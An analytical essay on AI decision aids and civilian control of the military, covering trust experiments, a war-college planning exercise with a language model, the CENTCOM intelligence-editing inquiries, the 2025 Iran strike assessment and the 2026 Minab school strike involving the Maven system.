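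No one in the experiment had a reason to prefer one answer, either. A defence secretary who has promised a bombing campaign would want a building to be identified as a headquarters, and an officer's score on aircraft recognition does not predict how well the officer would resist that pressure. The task also tested only interpretation. Being good at identifying whose aircraft it is does not give an officer a better claim to decide whether shooting it down is worth the risk of war.

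### Decisions to strike

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system used in targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed the gap. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports that the team found no evidence of automation bias, which legal and ethical writers often assume, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limits.

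The gap in approval rates shows that people trusted the machine less than the analyst, but that may be justified, since a new system can deserve less trust. According to the abstract, the added detail led to more thoughtful evaluation, but a detailed explanation can also make a bad recommendation more persuasive.

The gap can widen at high collateral damage even if people's doubts about the machine stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a soldier puts the probability that a building is a military target at 0.92 when the report comes from an analyst and at 0.85 when the same report comes from a machine. If the soldier's threshold for approving a strike is 0.80, the soldier approves both strikes. If greater harm to civilians raises the threshold to 0.90, the soldier approves only the strike based on the analyst's report. The soldier interprets the reports the same way in both cases,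 but the value placed on civilian lives changes the threshold. Approval rates alone therefore cannot separate interpreting predictions from setting goals, the two tasks that civilian control tries to divide.

Participants in an experiment also know that nobody will die. The operators accused in press reports of over-trusting targeting software in Gaza were working in a war and had far more targets to process.

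Australian cadets appear to have made little use of AI advice in a 2024 experiment described in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues. In the experiment, 81 trainee officers played the gunner of a remotely controlled weapon, covering a reconnaissance team. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip, a stranger appeared carrying a weapon or something harmless, such as a camera or a phone, and the cadet could shoot by clicking a mouse. Their orders were to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those that object-recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong.

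The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether right or wrong. In one set of clips, the cadets did worse when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle, so some of them shot a harmless person, and correct labels did not measurably help. Dobos and colleagues had told the cadets that the labels might be inaccurate, and the researchers suggest that people prefer what they can see for themselves. With only 81 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

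Neither experiment shows how people treat advice they cannot check. The Australian cadets, like those at West Point in the easier rounds, could look at what the machine was describing. An intelligence officer who receives a label on a building in another country may have only that label to look at, as a minister almost always does.

### Planning with a language model

Wilcox and Metcalf observed officers working on problems of that kind in two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. The officers used Donovan, a tool from Scale AI that ran OpenAI's 2024 language model GPT-4o on a classified network.

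The players in the exercise of 18 July, a game set in the Pacific, were students on a course for the staff of theatre armies, the headquarters that run army operations across a region. Because of what they had seen in earlier trials, the organisers discouraged one team from using Donovan at the start. As soon as they permitted it, the team asked the tool for a solution. Donovan produced a plan that looked sound but didn't account for limits on resources. The team realised this thirty minutes into play, yet one member still deferred to the tool, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf judge that the team had anchored on the plan, meaning that it kept working from the first proposal. This delayed the necessary changes, and the team nearly lost the game as a result.

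In the exercise of 1 July, army strategists on their basic course drafted American policy positions after a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. But the lead facilitator noticed that they had left out Taiwan, which did not appear in the scenario, the students' papers or Donovan's advice.

One exercise with one model cannot establish Wilcox and Metcalf's conclusion that generative AI is unable, by design, to reason about situations without precedent. The students also missed Taiwan, and the facilitator had noticed such omissions ever since the subject faded from the news. Staffs cling to bad plans written by people too, so one team's trouble with Donovan cannot show how much the tool added to that tendency. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential", and it is most useful for showing how the tool enters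 a discussion. Donovan supplied the first draft, and from then on the officers corrected its proposal instead of making their own. Wilcox and Metcalf therefore want planners to think a problem through before they consult the tool, and to set it aside when they no longer understand their own plan.

The two exercises also differ in whose work the tool was doing. Staff officers are responsible for working out whether a force has the resources for a plan, which is a factual question. How aggressively the United States should respond to a cyberattack depends on its aims, and in a real crisis the president would decide. In the July exercise, a model proposed one level of aggression and a group of officers chose a lower one. A president who saw only the finished paper would not know that the model had proposed a more aggressive response or that the officers had chosen a milder one.

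### What senior officers mean by trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed more senior officers, who were students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The United States will draw future generals and admirals from this group. Each officer read nine short descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army was using in a large war. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how much it acted on its own, how many civilians died and who regulated it. The officers then rated their trust in the technology, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

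Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control, and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. The number of civilian deaths had the largest effect, with trust falling to 0.47 at the highest toll. Officers trusted regulated systems more than unregulated ones, and trust was almost the same under international rules (0.67) and American ones (0.66). Officers who favoured congressional approval for military AI also reported more trust, but the statistical evidence is weak.

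Lushenko defines trust as the expectation that a technology will perform reliably. The officers surveyed evidently considered more than reliability, since a reliable system can still kill many people. One weighed the "ratio of civilian casualties to US soldiers saved" and would accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many American soldiers. That is a judgment about what lives are worth, and in a democracy political leaders are supposed to set limits on such judgments. The survey does not show that this officer would put a personal ratio above orders. But when a general tells a minister that he distrusts a system, the minister should ask whether the general doubts its accuracy or objects to its results.

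Lushenko presents the survey as evidence about strategic decisions, but the officers were rating a technology used by an army already at war, not advice on whether to fight. He acknowledges that a questionnaire cannot reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis, and suggests that later surveys use explicitly strategic scenarios.

### What people will leave to a machine

In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people about military uses of AI in January 2026, with 1,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan, Germany, France, Spain, Italy and Finland. Respondents rated six uses from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses ranged from finding supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

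In every country, people preferred the three non-lethal uses to the three lethal ones and rated the fully autonomous defence system lowest. But that system's average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. Using AI to identify targets for air strikes scored above the midpoint in every country. Jungherr and colleagues describe public opinion as conditionally permissive, with unease concentrated on machines that kill without human control. They did not survey Ukraine, Israel or Russia, where people have more direct experience of such weapons.

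Specialists are firmer about nuclear weapons. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed 111 current and former officials, military officers and outside experts for its *AI and the Future of National Security*. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 96 per cent of them agreed that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Some also complained of a "lack of technical expertise among senior officials", which is an opinion about who can interpret AI, not a test of that ability. Both surveys asked how much to leave to a machine, so respondents who wanted a human to decide could have meant either a president or a general.

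## Pressure on intelligence analysts: Central Command in 2014–2015 and the Iran strike assessment of 2025

Unlike the participants in these experiments, intelligence analysts sometimes have superiors who want a particular answer. In 2015, analysts at US Central Command, the headquarters that runs American operations in the Middle East, complained that their superiors were making reports on the war against Islamic State too optimistic. In 2025, a Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) assessment of air strikes on Iran contradicted President Trump, and two months later the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, dismissed the agency's director. Both disputes were about assessments made by people, not AI, but a model's prediction would enter the same process, in which analysts write drafts, superiors edit them and someone briefs a leader.

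### How a report moved through Central Command

Islamic State captured the Iraqi city of Mosul in June 2014, and American air strikes against it began in August. At about the same time, Major General Steven Grove became director of Central Command's intelligence directorate, with a civilian, Gregory Ryckman, as his deputy. Intelligence staff normally assess the enemy and leave friendly forces to the operations staff, but few American troops remained in Iraq, so Grove's analysts had to assess the Iraqi army too. Central Command was training and advising that army, so a report that the Iraqis were losing reflected poorly on the command's own work.

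The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Unclassified Report of Investigation on Allegations Relating to USCENTCOM Intelligence Products* (2017) describes how a daily report was produced. An analyst gathered incoming messages and wrote a draft. A team chief, a division chief and then William Rizzio, the senior civilian analyst, reviewed it in turn, and each could edit it or send it back. Rizzio would be in the office at 3 a.m. to get slides to Grove by 4.30, an hour before they were due. Grove and Ryckman made their own changes, and Grove approved the report before it went to the commander, General Lloyd Austin. The analyst, who had often gone home by then, saw the changes only in the published version and seldom heard the reasons for them. Grove's predecessor had controlled the process much less and sometimes first saw the slides at the morning briefing.

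On 28 May 2015 an analyst complained to the DIA's inspector general that the directorate's leaders were imposing a "false narrative" in which Iraqi forces did well and Islamic State struggled. He said they used many edits, large and small, whose effect built up over months. A second analyst made a similar complaint. Investigators later found that editors had changed "flee" to "leave" and "slow progress" to "deliberate progress" in reports on Iraqi troops. Grove, Ryckman and Rizzio denied distorting anything, and other witnesses said the leaders wanted standard military terms and less emotional language.

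### What the two inquiries found

Three Republican congressmen carried out the first inquiry. Their House Joint Task Force (2016) compared Central Command's assessments of four campaigns in Iraq with those of other intelligence agencies and with what happened. The command's assessments were consistently more positive than the other agencies' and usually more optimistic than events justified. Senior leaders used reports from American and allied units in the field as grounds for softening analysts' drafts, and no one interviewed could give an example of a field report that had made an assessment more pessimistic. In an official survey answered by 125 of the command's analysts and managers, 40 per cent said they had experienced an attempt to distort or suppress intelligence in the past year.

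The task force had limited evidence. It interviewed ten people and spoke to the original complainant by phone. Four other analysts declined, Pentagon officials sat in on the interviews, and the Pentagon supplied only some of the documents requested. The Los Angeles Times' *Republican House report says U.S. military manipulated intelligence on Islamic State* (2016) noted that the task force's report did not suggest the White House had tried to manipulate intelligence. Mike Pompeo, one of the three congressmen, used stronger language than the report, saying in a statement quoted by Courthouse News that the command's intelligence leaders had "manipulated" its products to play down the threat.

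The Department of Defense Inspector General had far more evidence. His staff interviewed 120 witnesses and searched more than 17 million files. They found no falsified facts, no intentional or systematic distortion, and no misconduct. But almost half of the intelligence centre's analysts who gave an opinion believed that someone was skewing the intelligence. The report blamed the leaders for failing to explain their edits or respond to the complaints.

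The investigators also randomly sampled 140 of the 1,301 reports and were able to compare the first draft with the final version for 137 of them. They looked at each report's overall tone and at individual edits.

| Changes between first draft and final version | More optimistic about the war | More pessimistic about the war |
|---|---|---|
| Overall tone on Islamic State | 5 | 9 |
| Overall tone on Iraqi forces | 8 | 6 |
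| Individual edits on Islamic State | 30 | 15 |
| Individual edits on Iraqi forces | 7 | 8 |

Thirty edits made Islamic State look weaker and 15 made it look stronger, which fits the complainants' allegation. This difference was not statistically significant at the 90 per cent level in the investigators' test, but the 9-to-5 split in overall tone, which went against the allegation, was. Treating each change as an independent coin toss gives the opposite results. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 15 would occur about 4 per cent of the time, and one at least as uneven as 9 to 5 about 42 per cent of the time. This is only a rough check, because one editor could make several related changes to the same report and the sample did not represent all types of report equally. Still, the sample is weak evidence for either side.

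It also could not detect anything that analysts left out of their first drafts, because an editor has no need to change a draft that is already optimistic. The investigators concluded that some analysts had censored themselves because they thought their leaders preferred a certain story. This resembles the "indirect politicisation" that Brooks describes.

The two inquiries largely addressed different questions, so their findings conflict less than they appear to. The House task force asked whether the reports were too optimistic, while the inspector general concentrated on whether anyone had meant to distort them. Some of the inspector general's witnesses from other agencies agreed that Central Command was more positive than they were, though others saw no great difference. An intelligence official deployed with the campaign placed the command's assessments on the "most aspirational side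 of the spectrum".

The inquiries disagree about the field reports. The task force found "no justifiable reason" for using them in the way it described. The inspector general thought Grove was cautious and valued the views of people on the ground, and that this sometimes kept unconfirmed intelligence out of assessments that could have included it with a caveat. Both accounts could be true, because a cautious director who relies on the units training an army will probably hear good news about that army, whatever he intends. The evidence that the assessments were biased is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that officers set out to mislead their civilian superiors, which politicisation from below would require, is much weaker.

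### The Iran assessment

American bombers struck Iran's nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June 2025. Hours later, Trump declared Iran's nuclear programme "obliterated", although the intelligence agencies had not yet released any formal assessment, according to Just Security's *Intelligence Implications of the Shifting Iran Strike Narrative*. The same article says the DIA produced a preliminary report within 24 hours. The report's contents leaked. Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) reported that the DIA estimated the strikes had set the programme back by only a few months. The DIA also found that Iran had moved much of its highly enriched uranium before the strikes, according to The Irish Times' *US intelligence report says strikes on Iran did not destroy two nuclear* (2025).

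A senior DIA official described the report to CBS News (2025) as a "preliminary, low confidence assessment". In intelligence work, confidence refers to the quality of the evidence for a conclusion. Low confidence means that the conclusion may change, but it does not support the opposite conclusion.

Hegseth set out his objections at a press conference on 26 June, which Iran Watch's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Joint Chiefs of Staff Chairman Gen. Dan* (2025) reproduces. He said the DIA had admitted in the report that a proper assessment would take weeks, that the report had gaps, and that it depended on several "linchpin" assumptions, so an error in one could invalidate the rest. The DIA had not coordinated the report with other agencies. Hegseth also cited CIA director John Ratcliffe's announcement of new intelligence, from a historically reliable source, that several key facilities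 would take years to rebuild. He accused the leaker of having an agenda and reporters of wanting the strikes to have failed.

General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was more careful. He said the bombs had hit their aim points at Fordow and exploded as designed, but left the damage assessment to the intelligence agencies because "we don't grade our own homework". In 2014, Central Command's analysts had been assessing their own command's operations. The assessment was not fully independent of the command in 2025 either, since the Irish Times reported that the DIA's findings rested on a preliminary damage assessment by Central Command.

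Ratcliffe and the DIA were partly predicting different things. Ratcliffe was predicting how long it would take to rebuild particular facilities, and the DIA how soon Iran could resume its programme. Just Security pointed out that both could be right, because Iran might not need to rebuild all three sites to make a weapon.

Later evidence partly supports both sides. Five months after the war, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* judged that the three main sites were largely destroyed and had seen little significant activity since, which is closer to the administration's account. But early in 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, reported that uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, not far short of weapons grade, was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, which means the programme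 was not obliterated. Diplomats said the complex seemed largely unharmed, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026).

The estimate of a few months may never get a fair test. It concerned what Iran could do, and the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told the Senate in written testimony in March 2026 that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability. Inspectors, who had no access to the enrichment plants, saw activity at Natanz and Fordow but could not establish its purpose (PBS News, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*). The United States launched a new war on Iran on 28 February 2026, and the Institute for Science and International Security (2026) reported in June that the IAEA had stopped its verification work there after that date.

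### Telling a challenge from politicisation

Superiors are supposed to question estimates, so an angry minister or a heavily edited draft does little to prove improper pressure. It helps to ask whether the person objecting offered new evidence, whether the analysts' disagreement stayed on the record, and whether anyone's career suffered for disagreeing.

Grove and Ryckman offered as evidence field reports that their analysts lacked, and Hegseth offered the CIA's new source. But the field reports apparently moved assessments in only one direction, whereas Churchill's questions to his planners could have moved theirs either way. The CIA's source was a proper reason to revise the DIA's estimate, but it cannot explain why Trump announced the result before the assessment. Hegseth also faulted the DIA's report for appearing only a day and a half after the strikes, but he did not apply that standard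 to the president, who had spoken within hours.

Central Command kept poor records of disagreement. In the inspector general's sample, edits changed the tone of 32 reports. Investigators could identify who made the changes, or at what level, for only nine of them, and could find a reason for only one. The leaders also restricted formal comments on other agencies' drafts to senior staff. They said they had never meant to stop informal discussion between analysts, but many analysts thought they had. Other agencies still wrote their own assessments, which let the House task force make its comparison.

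The DIA's report stated the uncertainties in its assessment, which made it easier to criticise fairly. But the public learned of it through a leak, and the administration then said it would share less intelligence with Congress. Just Security recommended that career analysts brief legislators alongside political appointees, so that Congress could hear where they differed.

The evidence on whether leaders threatened analysts' careers is the most troubling and the hardest to interpret. At a meeting in October 2014, analysts complained that their leaders were "cooking the books". One wrote to colleagues afterwards that Rizzio had twice told anyone not "on board" to find work elsewhere. Others at the meeting thought he was asking his exhausted staff to work as a team. The House task force suspected that some analysts had declined interviews for fear of reprisals, but it did not establish that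 anyone had suffered them.

Hegseth dismissed the DIA's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, on 22 August 2025. Military Times' *Hegseth fires head of Defense Intelligence Agency* (2025) reports that he also fired the chief of the Navy Reserve and a Navy SEAL admiral. Strobel, Robertson and Lamothe's *Hegseth fires head of Defense Intelligence Agency, Lt. Gen. Jeffrey Kruse* reports only one reason for Kruse's dismissal, "loss of confidence", a phrase Hegseth had used for other dismissals that year. In *Statement of Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025), Warner accused the administration of treating intelligence as a "loyalty test". The timing supports his accusation, but the wider purge is another possible explanation, and no public evidence shows that Hegseth fired Kruse because of the Iran report.

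The record from May 2025 is clearer. Gabbard fired two senior officials of the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for all the agencies, after the council contradicted Trump's grounds for deporting alleged members of a Venezuelan gang. Just Security cites emails in which her chief of staff had pushed for "some rewriting" so that nobody could use the assessment against Gabbard or Trump. He gave a political reason for changing an estimate, whereas Hegseth's objections to the DIA report were technical. But analysts who had watched those dismissals might reasonably have seen Kruse's as punishment too. If they did, their estimates could become politicised without any further order from above.

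### Where someone could bend a model's output

Applying these disputes to AI requires inference, but the same four openings would exist if a model had made the original estimates.

The choice of data is one way to influence a model's output. Ryckman told an analyst "NEVER" to comment on certain Iraqi army actions without confirmation from the forward headquarters, and later softened this to "VERY SELDOM". If a staff applied such a rule to a model's input data, it would leave out reports of retreats that the headquarters had not confirmed, and the model's estimate of the army's strength would rise without anyone editing the score. The effect would last longer if engineers trained the next version on the command's published assessments, because the model would then reproduce the editors' preferences. The inspector general advised the command to avoid blanket rules that exclude sources of intelligence.

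Staff can also skew a commander's view by setting a higher threshold for reporting bad news than good. Some of Central Command's analysts said that bad news needed more proof, and others denied it. In an invented example, a well-calibrated model scores 100 reported Iraqi gains and 100 reported setbacks in a month. In each group it gives 40 reports a probability of 0.90 and 60 a probability of 0.70, so about 78 gains and 78 setbacks happened. If the staff pass on gains that score at least 0.60 but only setbacks that score at least 0.80, the commander sees 100 gains and 40 setbacks. An even month then looks like a clear success, even though nobody has falsified anything.

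Different standards of proof for good and bad news can be legitimate when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. In war, this is often a reason to accept bad news on less proof, since a missed warning can get soldiers killed. The inspector general recommended passing on warnings about threats to troops quickly, even from a single unconfirmed source. The commander and the civilians above him should decide how many false alarms to accept for each timely warning, but an editor who quietly raises the standard of proof for bad news makes that decision for them.

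Editors can also change an assessment when they summarize it. Central Command cut its daily summary from more than ten pages to two or three because Austin wanted something shorter. When Islamic State attacked the Al Asad air base in February 2015, the summary called the attack unsuccessful and left out that the attackers had got through the perimeter before they died. The inspector general accepted this because the commander had received the full facts by other routes, but a minister who receives only the summary would not learn them. A language model told to shorten the DIA's report could likewise keep the estimate of "a few months" and drop the low confidence, the gaps and the assumptions.

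Finally, the person giving the briefing can leave things out. In her written testimony of March 2026, Gabbard repeated that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment programme. Time (2026) pointed out that this appeared to contradict Trump's defence of the new war, which was that Iran had been two weeks from a nuclear weapon. When Gabbard spoke to the Senate committee, she omitted the passage and said that Iran had been "trying to recover", according to Al-Monitor's *Gabbard no sign Iran was rebuilding nuclear program after June strikes* (2026). Senators could question her about the difference because they had both versions, and Jewish Insider (2026) reports that she blamed a lack of time and stood by the written one.

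A model would give an official who briefs selectively more results to choose from. An analyst needs hours to rewrite an assessment, and colleagues may notice, but an official could run a model twenty times with slightly different data or instructions and show a minister only the most convenient result. An inspector could discover this if staff had kept the other nineteen results. At Central Command, staff deleted old drafts from some shared folders in early 2015 to free storage space. Investigators had to look for copies in other folders and in emails, where they believed most of the drafts had survived.

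## The Maven system in the 2026 war on Iran

Central Command, where analysts had complained about edited reports in 2015, also ran the American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. It planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, software from the data company Palantir. On the first day, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. A preliminary American inquiry found US forces responsible. Public evidence suggests the main cause was an old record that people failed to correct and then failed to check. It is still uncertain how much the software contributed, partly because the Pentagon has not released its findings.

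### From sensor data to a strike

Project Maven, which sorted drone video when Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote about it in 2020, now covers most of the steps in a strike. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a platform that puts satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around each potential target, and an analyst is supposed to confirm or reject the label. Once the user selects a target, the platform ranks the available aircraft and missiles by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike and watch the result on the same screen.

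The school got onto the target list in a different way. The DIA keeps a database of thousands of potential enemy locations, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Each location has a number and an agency responsible for updating it. Planners built their target lists for Iran before the war, partly from Israeli intelligence. Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The ranking involved judgment as well as prediction, but no public account explains who set the criteria Maven used to rank targets.

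Reports differ on what Claude, Anthropic's language model, contributed within Maven. CSIS describes language models in Maven as a way to question the data in ordinary language, find patterns across thousands of detections and develop possible courses of action. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Both descriptions could fit the same process, since a point of interest becomes a target only when someone nominates and approves it. Akram-Boshar (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* that the administration acknowledged in a federal lawsuit that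 it had also used Elon Musk's Grok in the war.

People have to vet every target, whether or not software suggested it. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that legal advisers review each nominated target and that a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves it. Decisions on sensitive targets can be referred higher, but a record that lists a school as a military building gives no reason to do so. Nobody has publicly established who approved the strike on the school.

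British doctrine separates two of these checks more clearly. Summers (2026) explains in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that the legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether to carry it out. A lawful strike might still anger a country whose help is needed for a peace settlement. The former official who described the American process to the Post mentioned lawyers and commanders, but nobody with the policy adviser's job.

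The main political decisions came earlier. President Trump ordered the campaign, and CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) says its aim was "to dismantle the Iranian regime's security apparatus". Trump also made Iran's navy a top priority, to stop it from interfering with shipping. Hegseth had promised an "AI-first" strategy in January, and the Pentagon's new policy required the department to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release. These decisions set the campaign's purpose and much of its pace. Neither the president nor the defence secretary had to look at individual buildings to make them, and no public report says that either reviewed the school as a target.

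### What the pace left for review

Central Command struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* gives a total of about 6,000 for the first 13 days, and by 6 April, 38 days into the war, the total had passed 13,000. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry put the tempo at more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours* repeats an official count that implies a much slower second day, unless the two totals were counted differently.

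The table shows how much time these figures would leave for review, assuming that 20 people each work 12 hours a day and review the targets during the same period in which the force strikes them. Twenty is about the number of people in a US Army targeting cell that used Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that the cell matched the performance of one from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000 staff.

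| Period | Targets | One target every | Staff time per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 86 seconds | 14 minutes |
| First 13 days | 6,000 | 3.1 minutes | 31 minutes |
| All 38 days | 13,000 | 4.2 minutes | 42 minutes |

The time in the last column has to cover all human work on a target, including the analyst's check, the legal review and the commander's approval. Central Command may well have used far more than 20 people. With 200, each target would have had ten times as much staff time, and with 2,000, each target on the first day could have had 24 hours. No public source says how many people reviewed targets or how long they took. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. That could be true whether reviewers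 spent ten seconds or an hour on each target.

The first assumption is also too harsh for the opening day, because planners had prepared many of those targets in advance. As an invented example, if an analyst needed half an hour to compare a listed building with a recent satellite image and a public map, 20 analysts working 12-hour days could check 1,000 buildings in just over two days. If each check took four hours, they would need about 17 days. The United States had planned for a possible war with Iran for decades, so the speed of the first day's strikes does not by itself explain why nobody caught an error that was years old.

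Even before the war, however, time for review was limited. Planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks, and three people familiar with the vetting process told the Washington Post that older targets may not have received a fresh review because of the campaign's speed and scale. Many targets struck later in the war could not have had an early review. General Caine said that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets emerged in real time, LatestLY reports, an average of one every 14 minutes, day and night. At such volumes, even a low error rate does great harm. If one in 200 of the 13,000 targets were wrong, the force would have struck 65 wrong sites.

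### The strike on the school

The missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school at about 11.20 am on 28 February. Staff had just heard that the war had begun and were calling parents to collect their children. Airwars (2026), an organisation that investigates civilian deaths in war, has identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children. The local prosecutor counted 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Early reports gave higher totals, but in April, after a detailed investigation, the prosecutor lowered the official figure from 168. Many reports call it a girls' school, but the prosecutor counted 73 boys among the dead pupils.

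The building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images show that it was walled off from the base by 2015, had its own entrances by early 2016 and had an outdoor play area by 2017. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, says that staff later reviewed the building several times without updating the database.

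According to the New York Times, as cited in the same summary, the imagery was seven years old. Imagery from about 2019 should already have shown the wall, the entrances and the play area, so its age cannot be the whole explanation. Either people looked at it and missed these features, or they relied on the database entry without looking closely. The wall and play area were good reasons to look again, though they did not prove that the building was a school.

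Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said this contributed directly to the strike. The sources are anonymous, and their account does not establish who saw the alerts or whether Maven displayed them.

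### What officials and the companies said

In the first days after the strike, political leaders made claims that the evidence did not support. On 9 March Trump suggested that Iran might have fired the missile, a Tomahawk, although Iran has none. The next day Hegseth said that Iran was firing missiles from schools. He had also told *60 Minutes* that the military was still investigating, but a US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that something had struck the school's site.

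Trump's statements contradicted the likely explanation, but there is no public evidence that he or Hegseth pressed investigators to change it. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike* reports that the preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible by 11 March, and that Trump said he would accept the results of the full investigation. With the Venezuelan gang assessment of 2025, by contrast, an official asked for the text to be rewritten. As of June, according to Airwars, the government had conceded only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the nearby base.

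Palantir and Anthropic declined to comment to the Washington Post in March. Anthropic was by then in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over limits on Claude's use. The Post reported that the company's lawyers relied on media reports when they claimed in its lawsuit that the military had attacked Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools. It is therefore unclear how much Anthropic itself knew about their use.

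### Which part of the decision failed

The evidence is strongest for a failure of data. The target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. The DIA is years late in replacing it, and Congress's auditors had pointed out long-standing deficiencies by 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine also asked about the outdated DIA information and the analyst's concern from 2019 (Office of Senator Kaine, 2026).

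The label "military building" was a false prediction, but it probably did not come from AI. American intelligence had classified the site as a naval facility years earlier. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes them calling it "human error in wartime". In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials blamed the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists.

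A later account, O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), gives AI a larger role. It lists outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI as the reported causes of the strike, without saying who reported them. Over-reliance on AI could have contributed even if people wrote the building's label. If Maven ranked the building highly and supplied exact coordinates, a busy officer could have assumed that the information about what stood there was equally reliable. But no published evidence shows how Maven ranked the school. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) similarly argue in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that AI amplified existing failures without necessarily producing the faulty intelligence.

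If CNN's sources are right, there is also good evidence of a failure of interpretation, because an alert that a record is years old is a reason to trust the record less. American procedure also includes target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used target vetting. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career in which he could barely find people to fill jobs in 2017.

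Interpretation shades into goal-setting where officials ignored an alert to save time. Suppose that q is the probability that an old record describes a building that has since become civilian, that L is the harm of striking such a building, and that checking always reveals the change at a cost of C in time and delay. Checking is worthwhile when

qL > C.

If one old record in 100 is wrong in this way, a check is worthwhile as long as its burden is less than a hundredth of the harm of a mistaken strike. Someone who skips the check may wrongly believe that such changes are much rarer, which is an error of interpretation, or may know the risk and value speed more, which is a judgment about civilian lives. The sources' word "expediency" suggests the second, but the officials concerned have not explained themselves publicly. The law also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a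 target, and Amnesty International argues that relying on such outdated intelligence would seriously violate that duty.

No evidence suggests that political leaders wanted to hit a school or knowingly accepted the risk to this one, but their goals may have made the error more likely. The New York Times reported that the DIA had historically paid less attention to Iran's navy than to its missiles, or to China and North Korea. When Trump made the navy a priority, the campaign needed those less-studied naval records. He was entitled to choose that aim, but someone had to tell him, or at least the planners, that the naval records needed more checking than the missile records. It is not known whether anyone did.

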